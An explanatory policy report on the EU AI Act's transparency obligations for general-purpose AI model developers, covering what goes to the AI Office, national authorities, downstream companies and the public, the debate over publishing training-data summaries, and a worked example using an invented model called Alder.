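# Transparency obligations for frontier AI developers in the EU: what regulators are told and what the public is told

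## Who must disclose what, and to whom

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to document how they built, trained and tested them. They must disclose most of that information to the European Commission or to business customers, and a small part to the public. Regulator-facing disclosure means giving information to an authority bound to confidentiality, and public disclosure means making it available for anyone to read.

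### Which models and companies the rules cover

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. The definition, reproduced with *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models that are still in research, development or prototyping and have not yet been released on the market.

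Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission looks first at how much computing went into training, counted in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for developers, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the computing needed to train a model with one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on a large dataset. The threshold is a rule of thumb, so a model above it can fall outside the rules if its abilities are narrow, and a versatile model below it can still be covered. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will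 base its enforcement on them.

The duties fall on the "provider", the Act's word for the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company based outside the EU counts as a provider as soon as it offers a model there, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. The law firm Taylor Wessing points to a recital of the Act under which a developer that builds its model into its own AI system, and puts that system on the market, has placed the model on the market too. Using a model internally can also count as placing it on the market if the company needs the model to deliver a product or service to others.

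Most companies that adapt someone else's model are not subject to the obligations for providers. The Commission considers them providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^24 operations of further training. Companies that exceed it have to document only their own changes and the new training data.

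### When a model poses systemic risk

Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The harm may be to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread through products built on the model.

According to *Article 51*, the European Commission's online edition of the provision as it stood in July 2026, a model belongs in the category if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that number if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

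A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. The notification may include arguments that the model does not belong in the category because it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The extra duties apply from the moment the model reaches the threshold, including while the Commission considers these arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer.

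The European Commission's overview page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the 10^25 threshold as under review. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the figure reflects the technology of 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. A higher threshold would release some developers from the safety duties, but it would not change what the public is entitled to see, because the one document that developers must publish is the same above and below the threshold.

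### The AI Office and the four audiences

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, is part of the European Commission rather than an independent agency, and the Act's references to it mean the Commission. The Office deals with these models directly, while national authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrective steps.

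| Audience | What it receives | When | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Technical documentation: design, training process, data, computing resources, energy use, test and evaluation results | On request | Article 53(1)(a), Annex XI |
| AI Office, systemic-risk models only | Notice that a model has reached or will reach 10^25 operations | Within two weeks | Article 52(1) |
| AI Office, systemic-risk models only | Reports of serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay | Article 55(1)(c) |
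| National authorities | The same technical documentation; incident reports "as appropriate" | Documentation on request, through the AI Office; incident reports without undue delay | Articles 53(1)(a) and 55(1)(c), Annex XI |
| Downstream companies | Intended tasks, usage policies, design and size, technical requirements, licence, type and origin of data | Without having to ask | Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII |
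| Public | A summary of the content used for training | On publication by the developer | Article 53(1)(d) |

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers must draw up the technical documentation in the first row and keep it current so that they can supply it on request. The AI Office may therefore not read the file for a given model. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which vary with the model's size and risk profile, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*. Article 53 names both the AI Office and national authorities as recipients, but in the Commission's account, national authorities ask the AI Office to request the documents for them, and only when they need the information for their own supervisory work.

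Downstream companies, which build someone else's general-purpose model into their own AI systems, are entitled to more information than the public but less than the regulator. Article 53 covers any company that intends to integrate the model, so it includes prospective customers as well as existing ones. *Annex XII* entitles these companies to know a model's architecture and number of parameters, which developers need not publish. It does not list evaluation results, computing resources or energy use. A developer must still give its customers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, which may be difficult without some test results, but the same provision protects trade secrets, which allows the developer to withhold some details.

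Article 53 also requires the developer to have and apply a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but does not require the policy to be published.

Developers of systemic-risk models have four further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. This work can produce extensive documentation, but Article 55 does not require developers to make any of it public. Information that authorities obtain under either Article, including trade secrets, is covered by the confidentiality rules of Article 78. Article 52(6) does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

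### The partial exemption for open-source models

Article 53 exempts some developers of open-source models from the documentation for authorities and downstream companies. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence, which lets anyone download, use, modify and pass it on, and must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The Commission interprets the licence condition strictly and does not accept a licence that comes with monetisation. A qualifying developer outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative in the EU.

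Providers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Disclosure about a smaller open model is therefore mainly public, which reverses the usual pattern. Anyone can access the summary and the model itself, but the AI Office has no Annex XI file to request.

### Dates and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to every general-purpose model that reaches the market on or after that date, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the first year it offered to work with developers, and it promised to treat signatories of the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 as acting in good faith even if they had not fully implemented the code. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a model released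 in July 2025 can lawfully go without a public summary until then, even though one released in September 2025 needed one at release.

WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Developers can be fined for ignoring a request, giving inaccurate information or refusing required access to a model. In serious cases, the AI Office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses with a developer how the developer meets its duties.

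### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a law commonly called the AI Omnibus, which the Official Journal published on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. It is best known for delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to certain systems in areas such as biometrics and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products.

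The delay does not apply to model developers, whose duties to the AI Office, their customers and the public remain the same. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as adopted, makes 43 amendments to the Act, but none changes Articles 51 to 55, Annexes XI to XIII, the AI Office's powers over models or the 2027 deadline for older models.

A few changes come close to adding a new duty. The closest is in Article 25(4), which covers suppliers to makers of high-risk systems. The amended text lists AI models among the things supplied. A developer whose model goes into a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's maker on the information, technical access and help the maker needs, and the amended Act sets fines for a breach. Releasing a general-purpose model under an open-source licence does not exempt its developer. But the agreement is a contract between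 two companies, and the duty has practical effect only once the high-risk rules apply.

With some exceptions, the amendment also makes the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company or its corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model. When the Office finds that such a system breaches the Act, it must publish the decision, including the company's name and any penalty.

### A voluntary code and a mandatory template

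Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice to turn the Act's short provisions into concrete steps. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies by other means, and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. The Commission says in an FAQ on the start of enforcement that most developers of the most advanced models have signed.

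Signing a code of practice gives a developer less legal protection than following an official European technical standard. Under the Act, a company that follows such a standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The recitals of the AI Omnibus state that codes of practice give no such presumption. Developers may demonstrate compliance by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but only until a standard is published.

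Article 53(1)(d) requires developers to write the public summary of training content "according to a template provided by the AI Office". The template is therefore mandatory even for a company that rejects the whole Code and for the developer of an exempt open-source model.

### Article 50 is a separate set of rules

The Act also uses the word "transparency" for the duties in Article 50, which cover what people learn while they use an AI system or look at its output. A chatbot's provider must make sure that users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect, and companies that publish deepfakes must label them. People must also be told when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits.

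These rules are easy to confuse with the rules for models because they took effect on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office's powers over models began. For systems already on the market by then, the AI Omnibus postponed the marking duty to 2 December 2026. Article 50 also has its own voluntary code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model has to follow both sets of rules, but a watermark on a picture doesn't show how the company trained or tested the model that made it.

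### The dispute over the public's share

Articles 53 and 55 require the developer to give the public one document, about training data. Test results, risk assessments and incident reports either go to the AI Office or stay inside the company. People disagree about whether the public should get more of this material and in what form, since a technical file that an outside researcher could check may mean nothing to most other readers.

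## Choosing the audience and the level of detail

Whether the public should see more than a summary of training data depends on what people would do with the additional detail. A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her book needs to know whether that book was in the training data. A business building a tool for doctors needs to know what kinds of questions the model gets wrong. A regulator checking whether the model could help someone make a weapon may need every test prompt and answer, which would not help the novelist.

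The one document that the AI Act requires developers to publish, a summary of training content, should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), writing for the digital policy group Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, identified the interests that justify access to information about training data and drafted a template to serve them. According to Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), these interests include copyright, privacy, academic freedom, protection against discrimination, consumer protection and fair competition, and the Commission adopted this framework in the notice that accompanies its template. Agreement on the interests did not settle how much detail to publish, partly because different interests call for different information. For example, a researcher who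 studies gender bias wants to know how the developer filtered its data, which would not help a novelist enforce copyright.

### Levels of disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosures about training data by whether the developer describes the data or gives someone access to them. The table applies these levels to the novelist's question.

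| Level | What the developer provides | What the novelist learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, types of source, processing, use of synthetic data, presence of copyrighted or personal material | Perhaps that the data include books |
| 1b. Supply chain information | How and from whom the developer got the data, licences, consent, vendors, pay of data workers | Whether her publisher sold a licence, if the developer names its licensors |
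| 2a. Membership query | A yes or no to the question whether a given document is in the data | Whether her book is there |
| 2b. Subset access | A sample, or some of the datasets | Nothing certain, unless her book is in the released part |
| 2c. Full access | The entire dataset for at least one stage of development | Whether her book is in that dataset, and in what form |

A description is enough for some purposes. Someone who wants to know what a developer did to improve data quality can read an account of the processing, and a customer who cares how the developer treats its data labelers needs information about the supply chain. An auditor checking whether the data represent a population fairly needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. For assurance about copyright, Shen and colleagues set the minimum at the membership query, which they say no current policy mandates.

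### One novelist's question

A California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, but an author may learn little from it. In its statement under that law, quoted by Shen and colleagues, Google says that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a text, so the same is true of almost any large collection of text from the web.

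The EU's template calls for more, but it does not require developers to identify individual works, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains. If a developer names a public dataset with a searchable index, the novelist can look for her title there. Licence information would help her if the developer named her publisher. Otherwise, she still would not know whether her book was used, because a developer can buy and scan a printed copy or download the text from a pirate site.

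A sample is hardly better. If a developer releases a random 1 percent of the books it used, any given book it used has a 99 percent chance of being absent from the sample. Publishing the whole dataset would settle the matter, but it would also give away free copies of books whose authors object and expose any personal data in the dataset. In a case that authors brought against OpenAI, a US federal court granted a narrower form of access by allowing the data owners to inspect training data.

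A membership query fits the question best, but it is hard to answer reliably. A search for an exact string of words will miss a translation or a paraphrase, and a search for a short phrase may find a review that quotes the book. The novelist also has to take a "no" on trust, since only someone with access to the training data can check it. She cannot rely on questioning the model either, because it may have trained on her book without ever reproducing it, and Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models completed, word for word, passages that were not in their training data.

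Even a reliable "yes" might not give her a legal claim. EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but rightsholders can opt out of it. If the exception covers training generative models, she also has to show that she opted out or that the developer had no lawful access to the book. The European Writers' Council, a federation of authors' associations, denies that the exception covers such training.

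A rightsholder needs a detailed answer, but only a very small audience has to see it. *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, a European Parliament resolution of March 2026, calls for an itemised list of every protected work that a developer used. It proposes that a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's Intellectual Property Office, could notify the rightsholders, so that the list itself would not have to be public. The resolution is a request to the Commission and has no legal force.

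### Why a disclosure can miss its purpose

The novelist's difficulty is an example of what Shen and colleagues call a specification gap, where the law requires too little information to achieve its purpose. Their discussion of copyright covers the Act's requirement for a copyright policy but overlooks the public summary in Article 53(1)(d), though they describe the Commission's template for it elsewhere. The gap remains even with the summary, because the summary does not list works.

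An enforcement gap exists when the law requires the right information but nobody makes sure that companies provide it accurately. The Stanford group's main example is American food labels, which inspired many proposals for "nutrition facts" about AI. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the labels on 48 percent of products misstated vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

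The EU has stronger means of enforcement than California, where AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and violations cost at most $2,500 each. The AI Act has a designated regulator, a standard template and far larger fines. Still, a missing summary is much easier to detect than an incomplete one, and the Act gives individuals no explicit right to sue over a false summary.

Accurate information may also change nothing, which the group calls an impact gap. Readers may not understand it or may have no better product to switch to. Companies can also change their wording instead of their conduct. After the United States made sesame a labelled allergen, more products began to list it as an ingredient, because companies risk less by declaring too much than too little. A developer can similarly protect itself by writing that its data "may include" every kind of material.

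Most of this evidence comes from food, mortgages and privacy notices. It gives good reason to expect that AI disclosures will often fail, but it does not measure how well the EU's summaries work.

### The case for telling only the regulator

When Google signed the Code of Practice, its chief lawyer, Kent Walker, warned that "requirements that expose trade secrets could chill European model development" (China Daily, 2025). In the United States, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law gives competitors "a roadmap" and forces the company to speak and to reveal trade secrets. The concern is plausible, because the quality of training data can matter more than the quantity, and companies that let anyone download a model often keep its data secret. Shen and colleagues point out that little is known about the data that made DeepSeek's R1, an openly available Chinese model,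 so good at mathematics and programming.

The best answer to concerns about trade secrets is that a list of sources does not reveal how a developer used them. A rival who learns that a developer used a certain novel does not learn how the developer filtered the text, how much weight it gave to fiction or how often it repeated the book in training. The European Parliament says in a resolution that merely naming the third-party content a company used reveals no trade secret under EU law. That seems too sweeping for a complete list, which could show rivals where to find rare material. In the same resolution, Parliament asks for trade secrets to be taken into account in records of web crawling. The Commission's template is a compromise that lets developers describe some commercially sensitive sources in general terms.

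There is little evidence about how much developers would lose by disclosing more. Anthropic's statement under the California law is more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's and covers how the company acquires and processes data, which suggests that the other two could have written more. Open Future argues that secrecy damages competition more than disclosure does, because it entrenches the companies that are already ahead.

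A safety test report may contain the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards, or answers that would help an attacker. Publishing this material would make it available to attackers, but the AI Office could use it to check whether a fix worked.

But only part of such a report is dangerous to publish. A developer can publish what it tested, how many attempts it made, how often they succeeded and what it concluded, and send the prompts and answers only to the AI Office. Outside experts could then judge whether the test was serious, although they could not repeat it. Sometimes even the success rate is sensitive, because attackers can use it to decide where to concentrate, and the developer may have to withhold it until it has fixed the weakness. The developer therefore has to judge, for each result, what attackers could use.

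A company that publishes the sources of its training data may be supplying evidence for lawsuits against it. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally choose to break a transparency law if the penalty is smaller than what it could lose in a copyright or privacy case. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, which followed a 2024 meeting organised by Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI, reports that lawsuits have already led organisations to limit what they disclose about training data.

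Rightsholders reply that the Act requires a summary precisely so that they can bring well-founded claims. IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), which 40 organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers signed, makes this point against both the template and the Code. The reply is strong in principle, but in practice the most candid company becomes the easiest to sue.

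The European Parliament wants to reverse that incentive by making it riskier for developers to withhold information. Under its proposal, if a developer did not fully meet its transparency duties, the law would presume that it had used the claimant's work, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. If the developer lost, it would also pay the claimant's reasonable legal costs.

An engineer who knows that journalists, rivals and claimants will read a report has reason to write cautiously. If the report is confidential, the same engineer might admit that a test was rushed or that nobody understands a result. The AI Office needs such admissions, and it might not get them if every report had to be public.

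Confidentiality allows a company to be candid, however, but does not guarantee that it will be. A company can also be evasive with a regulator, especially one it depends on for market access, and it may expect outsiders to obtain the document eventually through a court or an access request. The threat of a fine for inaccurate information may encourage honesty more than the promise of secrecy does. The statements under AB 2013 show that public documents can be vague, but not that confidential ones are franker, because outsiders have no confidential versions to compare them with.

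### The case for publication

**Outside checking.** Many people know things about a model that the regulator does not. A worker who labelled data knows what the job paid, a publisher knows whether it sold a licence, and a website operator can check its logs for the developer's crawler. Any of them could expose a false statement, but only if they can read it. Shen and colleagues expect that checks on supply chain information may have to begin with complaints from such people. Competitors can also challenge a statement, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did when it sued Coca-Cola over its pomegranate claims.

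The weakness of this argument is that outsiders can check only some of what they read. Nobody can tell by questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the developer left a source off its list. The AI Office can demand the records, so it can better judge whether a disclosure is complete. Outsiders also can't check statements that are too vague to test. Open Future warns that a developer could meet the template's requirement on illegal content with such a statement, by writing that it uses "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms".

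In the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, researchers supported by Mozilla criticise the summary template but call the duty to publish a summary the best chance, for now, of learning what goes into the leading models.

The AI Office does not bring copyright claims for authors, so what it reads in confidence does not directly help them enforce their rights. In the European Writers' Council's *EWC's Position on the GPAI Code of Practice and the Template* (2025), its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, says that the template "actively prevents the enforcement of rights for individual works" because it requires no documentation by title. In *Cultural and Creative Sectors in the Age of AI* (2026), the council again asks for records "title by title" and complains that authors bear the burden of proof without access to the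 evidence.

The Commission can answer that the legislators never promised such a list. The recital on the summary, which the European Commission's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* quotes, calls for a document that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". This is a good legal defence of the template, but it concedes the authors' practical point, since they will rarely be able to tell from a general summary whether to sue. But their argument supports access to information about their own works, which a confidential register with a query service could provide without a public list.

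People whose writing and personal data go into a model, or who bear the risks of its use, have a reason to know about the model even if they have no legal claim. During the debate on California's AB 2013, a State Assembly committee argued that consumers could not make informed purchases without knowing what data a product was built on. The California Labor Federation wanted workers to know about the data behind systems that might evaluate them.

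xAI's complaint contains the obvious objection: the law does not make clear what consumers would do with the information, so that competitors gain the most from it. There is support for this in other fields. American borrowers receive so many disclosures with a home loan, on as many as 50 different forms, that they struggle to understand the risks. Buyers of AI may also have little choice, because developers commonly train on as much of the internet as they can get.

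The argument from consent is stronger if it does not depend on consumers choosing between products. Journalists, academics and charities can read a technical document and explain it to others, who can then press legislators to change the rules. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for these intermediaries. A developer can give them more detail than most people would read, provided the format makes companies easy to compare.

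Confidential disclosure works only if someone at the regulator reads and understands the file. Shen and colleagues write that government agencies have few if any AI experts, and that checking food labels is too costly even for agencies with many scientists. Publication adds readers at no cost to the regulator and lets outsiders notice problems the regulator has overlooked.

The evidence is mainly American, and it applies less well to the AI Office, which supervises these models as its central task and can evaluate them itself. More readers can also mean more complaints, and the Stanford group warns that policing disclosures can draw staff away from policing more harmful conduct. But the Act leaves it to the AI Office to request technical documentation, so a small staff would have to choose which files to read. The case for publication is therefore strongest for facts that outsiders can check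 without the office's help.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Euronews (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was shorter and named 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. It no longer included some small firms from an earlier version, such as Accexible, and the Commission gave no reason for the change. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the list.

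Meta refused to sign any chapter of the Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. That summer, it signed another EU code, on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*). That code concerns the separate rules in Article 50, so signing it does not reverse Meta's refusal.

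xAI chose only the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, and the Commission's list still showed the same partial signature more than a year later. The company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions "an over-reach", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

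Whether a company has signed the transparency chapter is a poor guide to how much it will publish. Meta and xAI must provide the same public summary of training content as everyone else. According to the law firm Kennedys, signatories promise only to consider whether to publish anything further. A signatory can therefore fulfil the chapter while publishing only the legal minimum.

### Deciding about a single item

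A developer can use the following steps for each fact, test result or document.

1. **Find the legal minimum.** If the Act names a recipient, that recipient must get the item. The developer can still decide to tell others.
2. **Name a user and a decision.** "The public has an interest" is too vague, whereas "an author decides whether to make a claim" is specific enough.
3. **Choose the least detail that supports the decision.** If a general description would leave the user guessing, the developer should consider answering individual queries before it releases whole datasets.
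4. **Ask who could detect an error.** Those people need to see the item too, or the regulator must have the records and the staff to check it.
5. **Separate the harmful part.** A trade secret or a working attack may justify withholding one paragraph, but seldom the whole document.
6. **Pick the smallest audience that includes both the users and the checkers.** If the developer cannot identify them in advance, it should publish the item.

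The Act does not require a developer to publish the name of a firm that labels its training data or the wages that firm pays. Labour groups and customers could use this information to object to poor conditions, and a description is detailed enough for them. The workers are the most likely to notice a false figure, but the developer may have no list of them, and they cannot correct a file they cannot see. A rival might learn from the name which firm to hire, and the contract price could reveal something about the developer's costs. The developer should publish the name and the wages and keep the price confidential.

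## Compiling the technical documentation for regulators and downstream companies

The *Model Documentation Form* covers most of what a developer must tell authorities and customers about a model. A working group led by Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani wrote the form as part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025). It brings together the items that Annexes XI and XII of the AI Act require. Each item has boxes for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream companies, but not for the public, and a cross shows who should receive it.

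Signatories of the chapter commit to having all the information in the form on record when they place a model on the market, but they don't have to use the form itself. If a developer keeps to the recommended lengths, its written answers come to about 3,000 words, of which downstream companies receive about 1,100.

### Who receives each part of the form

| Group | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Downstream companies, without having to ask |
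|---|---|---|
| Identity and release | Developer's legal name, model name and versions, release dates, any earlier model it modifies, proof of authenticity | The same, except the proof of authenticity |
| Distribution and licence | Channels through which the model has reached the EU market, level of access, the licence | Channels open to them, type of licence |
| Architecture and size | Architecture, main design choices and reasons, number of parameters (a range for national authorities) | Architecture, range for the number of parameters |
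| Inputs and outputs | Types, such as text or images; maximum input size (AI Office only) | Types and maximum sizes |
| Permitted uses | Acceptable-use policy, intended uses, suitable kinds of product | The same, plus the hardware, software and other means needed to build the model in |
| Training process | Stages, methods, key choices and the reasons for them | Nothing |
| Data | Types and sources, selection, amount, scope, processing, checks for unsuitable material and bias | Types, categories of source, processing |
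| Computing power | Training time, number of operations, method of measurement | Nothing |
| Energy | Energy used for training, computing needed to run the model on a set task, methods of measurement | Nothing |

An authority's request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the authority's work at the time. National authorities also get less precise figures than the AI Office. For example, they learn that training took between three and six months, while the Office learns the number of days and how long each type of chip ran.

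The form gives downstream companies less information than the Act appears to require. Annex XII entitles them to the "number of parameters", but the form gives only a range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion, probably to protect trade secrets. Following the Code does not prove compliance with the Act, so a customer could still argue that it is entitled to the exact number.

The form also has no field for test results, although Article 53 requires every model's technical documentation to include "the results of its evaluation". The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had fields for evaluations and adversarial testing, but only for models with systemic risk. The final Code covers those models' tests in its safety chapter instead. The developer of a model without systemic risk should therefore attach its test results to the form.

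In the energy fields, developers report the computing a model needs for a standard task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), because the energy it consumes in use depends on the hardware and on how a company runs it. For training, they report energy in megawatt-hours. A developer may enter "N/A" if its cloud or hardware supplier withholds the figures needed for an estimate, but it must say what information it lacks.

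### Updating, answering and protecting the record

Measure 1.1 of the Transparency Chapter commits signatories to updating the file when the facts change, including when they release a new version of the same model. They must keep earlier versions of the file until ten years after the model went on the market. In the third draft, the ten years ran from the model's withdrawal. If a model is on sale from 2025 to 2032, its developer can discard old versions of the file in 2035 under the final text, but would have had to keep them until 2042 under the draft. A company that built the model into a product in 2032 could lose access to the old versions three years later.

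Under Measure 1.2, signatories publish a contact point for requests. The AI Office sets a deadline in each of its requests. Downstream companies can request information beyond their part of the form if they need it to integrate the model into their product or to comply with the Act, and the developer must answer them within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. The third draft required only an answer in "a timely manner", so the fixed deadline is a gain for downstream companies.

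OpenAI's contact point is a web form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, which also takes copyright complaints. Its help page, *EU AI Act*, directs customers to this form to request model documentation, but they should receive the basic documentation without having to ask.

Under Measure 1.3, signatories commit to checking the documentation's quality and integrity, retaining it as evidence of compliance and protecting it from unintended changes. The chapter encourages them to follow established technical standards but doesn't prescribe a method. A sensible minimum is to store each figure with the name of the person who supplied it, the date and the log or invoice it came from. The developer can then show how it arrived at an energy figure if the AI Office questions it two years later.

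### One model, five items

Suppose a developer sells access to Alder, an invented language model with 32 billion parameters. Training used 1,700 megawatt-hours of electricity and 2.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. The data came from the web, public datasets, a licensed news archive and users' conversations. Alder's acceptable-use policy forbids customers from rejecting job applicants without human review. The model is not open source, so the developer has to compile all of the technical documentation.

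| Item | AI Office, on request | National authority, on request | Downstream company, unasked | Public, by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 3.2 × 10^10 | 15–50 billion | 15–50 billion | Nothing |
| Training computing power | 2.4 × 10^24 operations, with method | 10^24 operations, with method | Nothing | Nothing |
| Energy use | 1.7 × 10^3 megawatt-hours, with method | The same | Nothing | Nothing |
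| Data sources | Categories, how the developer selected the data and obtained the rights | The same | Categories and a description of the processing | The summary of training content |
| Acceptable-use policy | Link or copy | Link or copy | Link or copy | Nothing |

One of Alder's customers makes a tool that ranks job applications. Such a tool counts as high-risk under the Act, and from December 2027 its maker will need its own technical file. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, the company must complete the file before it sells the tool and keep it up to date.

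The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to include the computing resources used to develop and train the system and, "where relevant", the scope and main characteristics of the training data and how the data were obtained, selected and labelled. The documentation must also give the tool's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. On Alder's training, the company has four ticked categories of data source and a description of how the developer cleaned the data. It has no information on computing power, data selection, labelling or checks for bias.

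Some of these gaps may not matter. Annex IV is about the finished system, and for models bought from others it mainly requires the company to explain how it used or modified them. The company might therefore reasonably describe its own development work in full and only outline Alder's training. Neither provision specifies how far back the account must go.

The company has to address accuracy, and it can test its own tool by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's age. If applicants over 55 rank lower, the company knows that it has a problem but not whether the cause is Alder's training data, its own instructions to the model, or both. Only authorities are entitled to the documentation field on the developer's measures against bias. A national authority checking the hiring tool could obtain that field through the AI Office, and would then know more about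 the tool's main component than the company that sells the tool.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) lists what suppliers may need to tell the makers of high-risk products. The think tank CERRE published the paper with support or input from organisations including its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The list includes how performance varies between uses and over time, what can make it deteriorate, known vulnerabilities and the scope of any testing. The form has no separate field for any of these. Another gap is that the maker of a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls, but if it accesses the model over the internet, it typically cannot see the logs that the model itself generates.

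### Getting the missing information

The hiring company can start by requesting the information under Measure 1.2. Annex XII sets only a minimum, and Article 53 also requires the information to enable customers to comply with the Act. The developer therefore can't refuse simply because the form doesn't mark the requested information for customers, although it can invoke trade secrets.

The company would do better to ask before the purchase, while it can still choose another model. The European Commission's *Article 25* already requires a written agreement with the developer, which could include Alder's test results by age and sex, a summary of the checks for bias, and notice of changes to the model.

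Contracts work less well in long supply chains. The hiring company might have no contract with Alder's developer because it uses Alder through a cloud service or through a chatbot that a third company has built on it. In more complex products, it may not know all the suppliers. Schnurr recommends passing requests along the existing contracts, so that the hiring company asks the chatbot company, which asks the developer. This is more practical than a separate agreement with every supplier, but each company in between can delay the answer or make it less informative. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not specify what the companies further up the chain owe one another.

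Under Article 25, when a company turns someone else's general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and targeted access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

Schnurr wants a similar opt-out for suppliers under Article 25(4), except for those that knowingly sell for high-risk uses, arguing that suppliers facing uncertain duties may stop serving fields such as medicine. But an opt-out could have much the same effect if most developers used it. Schnurr argues more persuasively that each request should relate to a specific duty of the customer, because a developer with thousands of customers could otherwise be overwhelmed by speculative questions. A customer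 can meet that standard by citing the point of Annex IV that it has to address.

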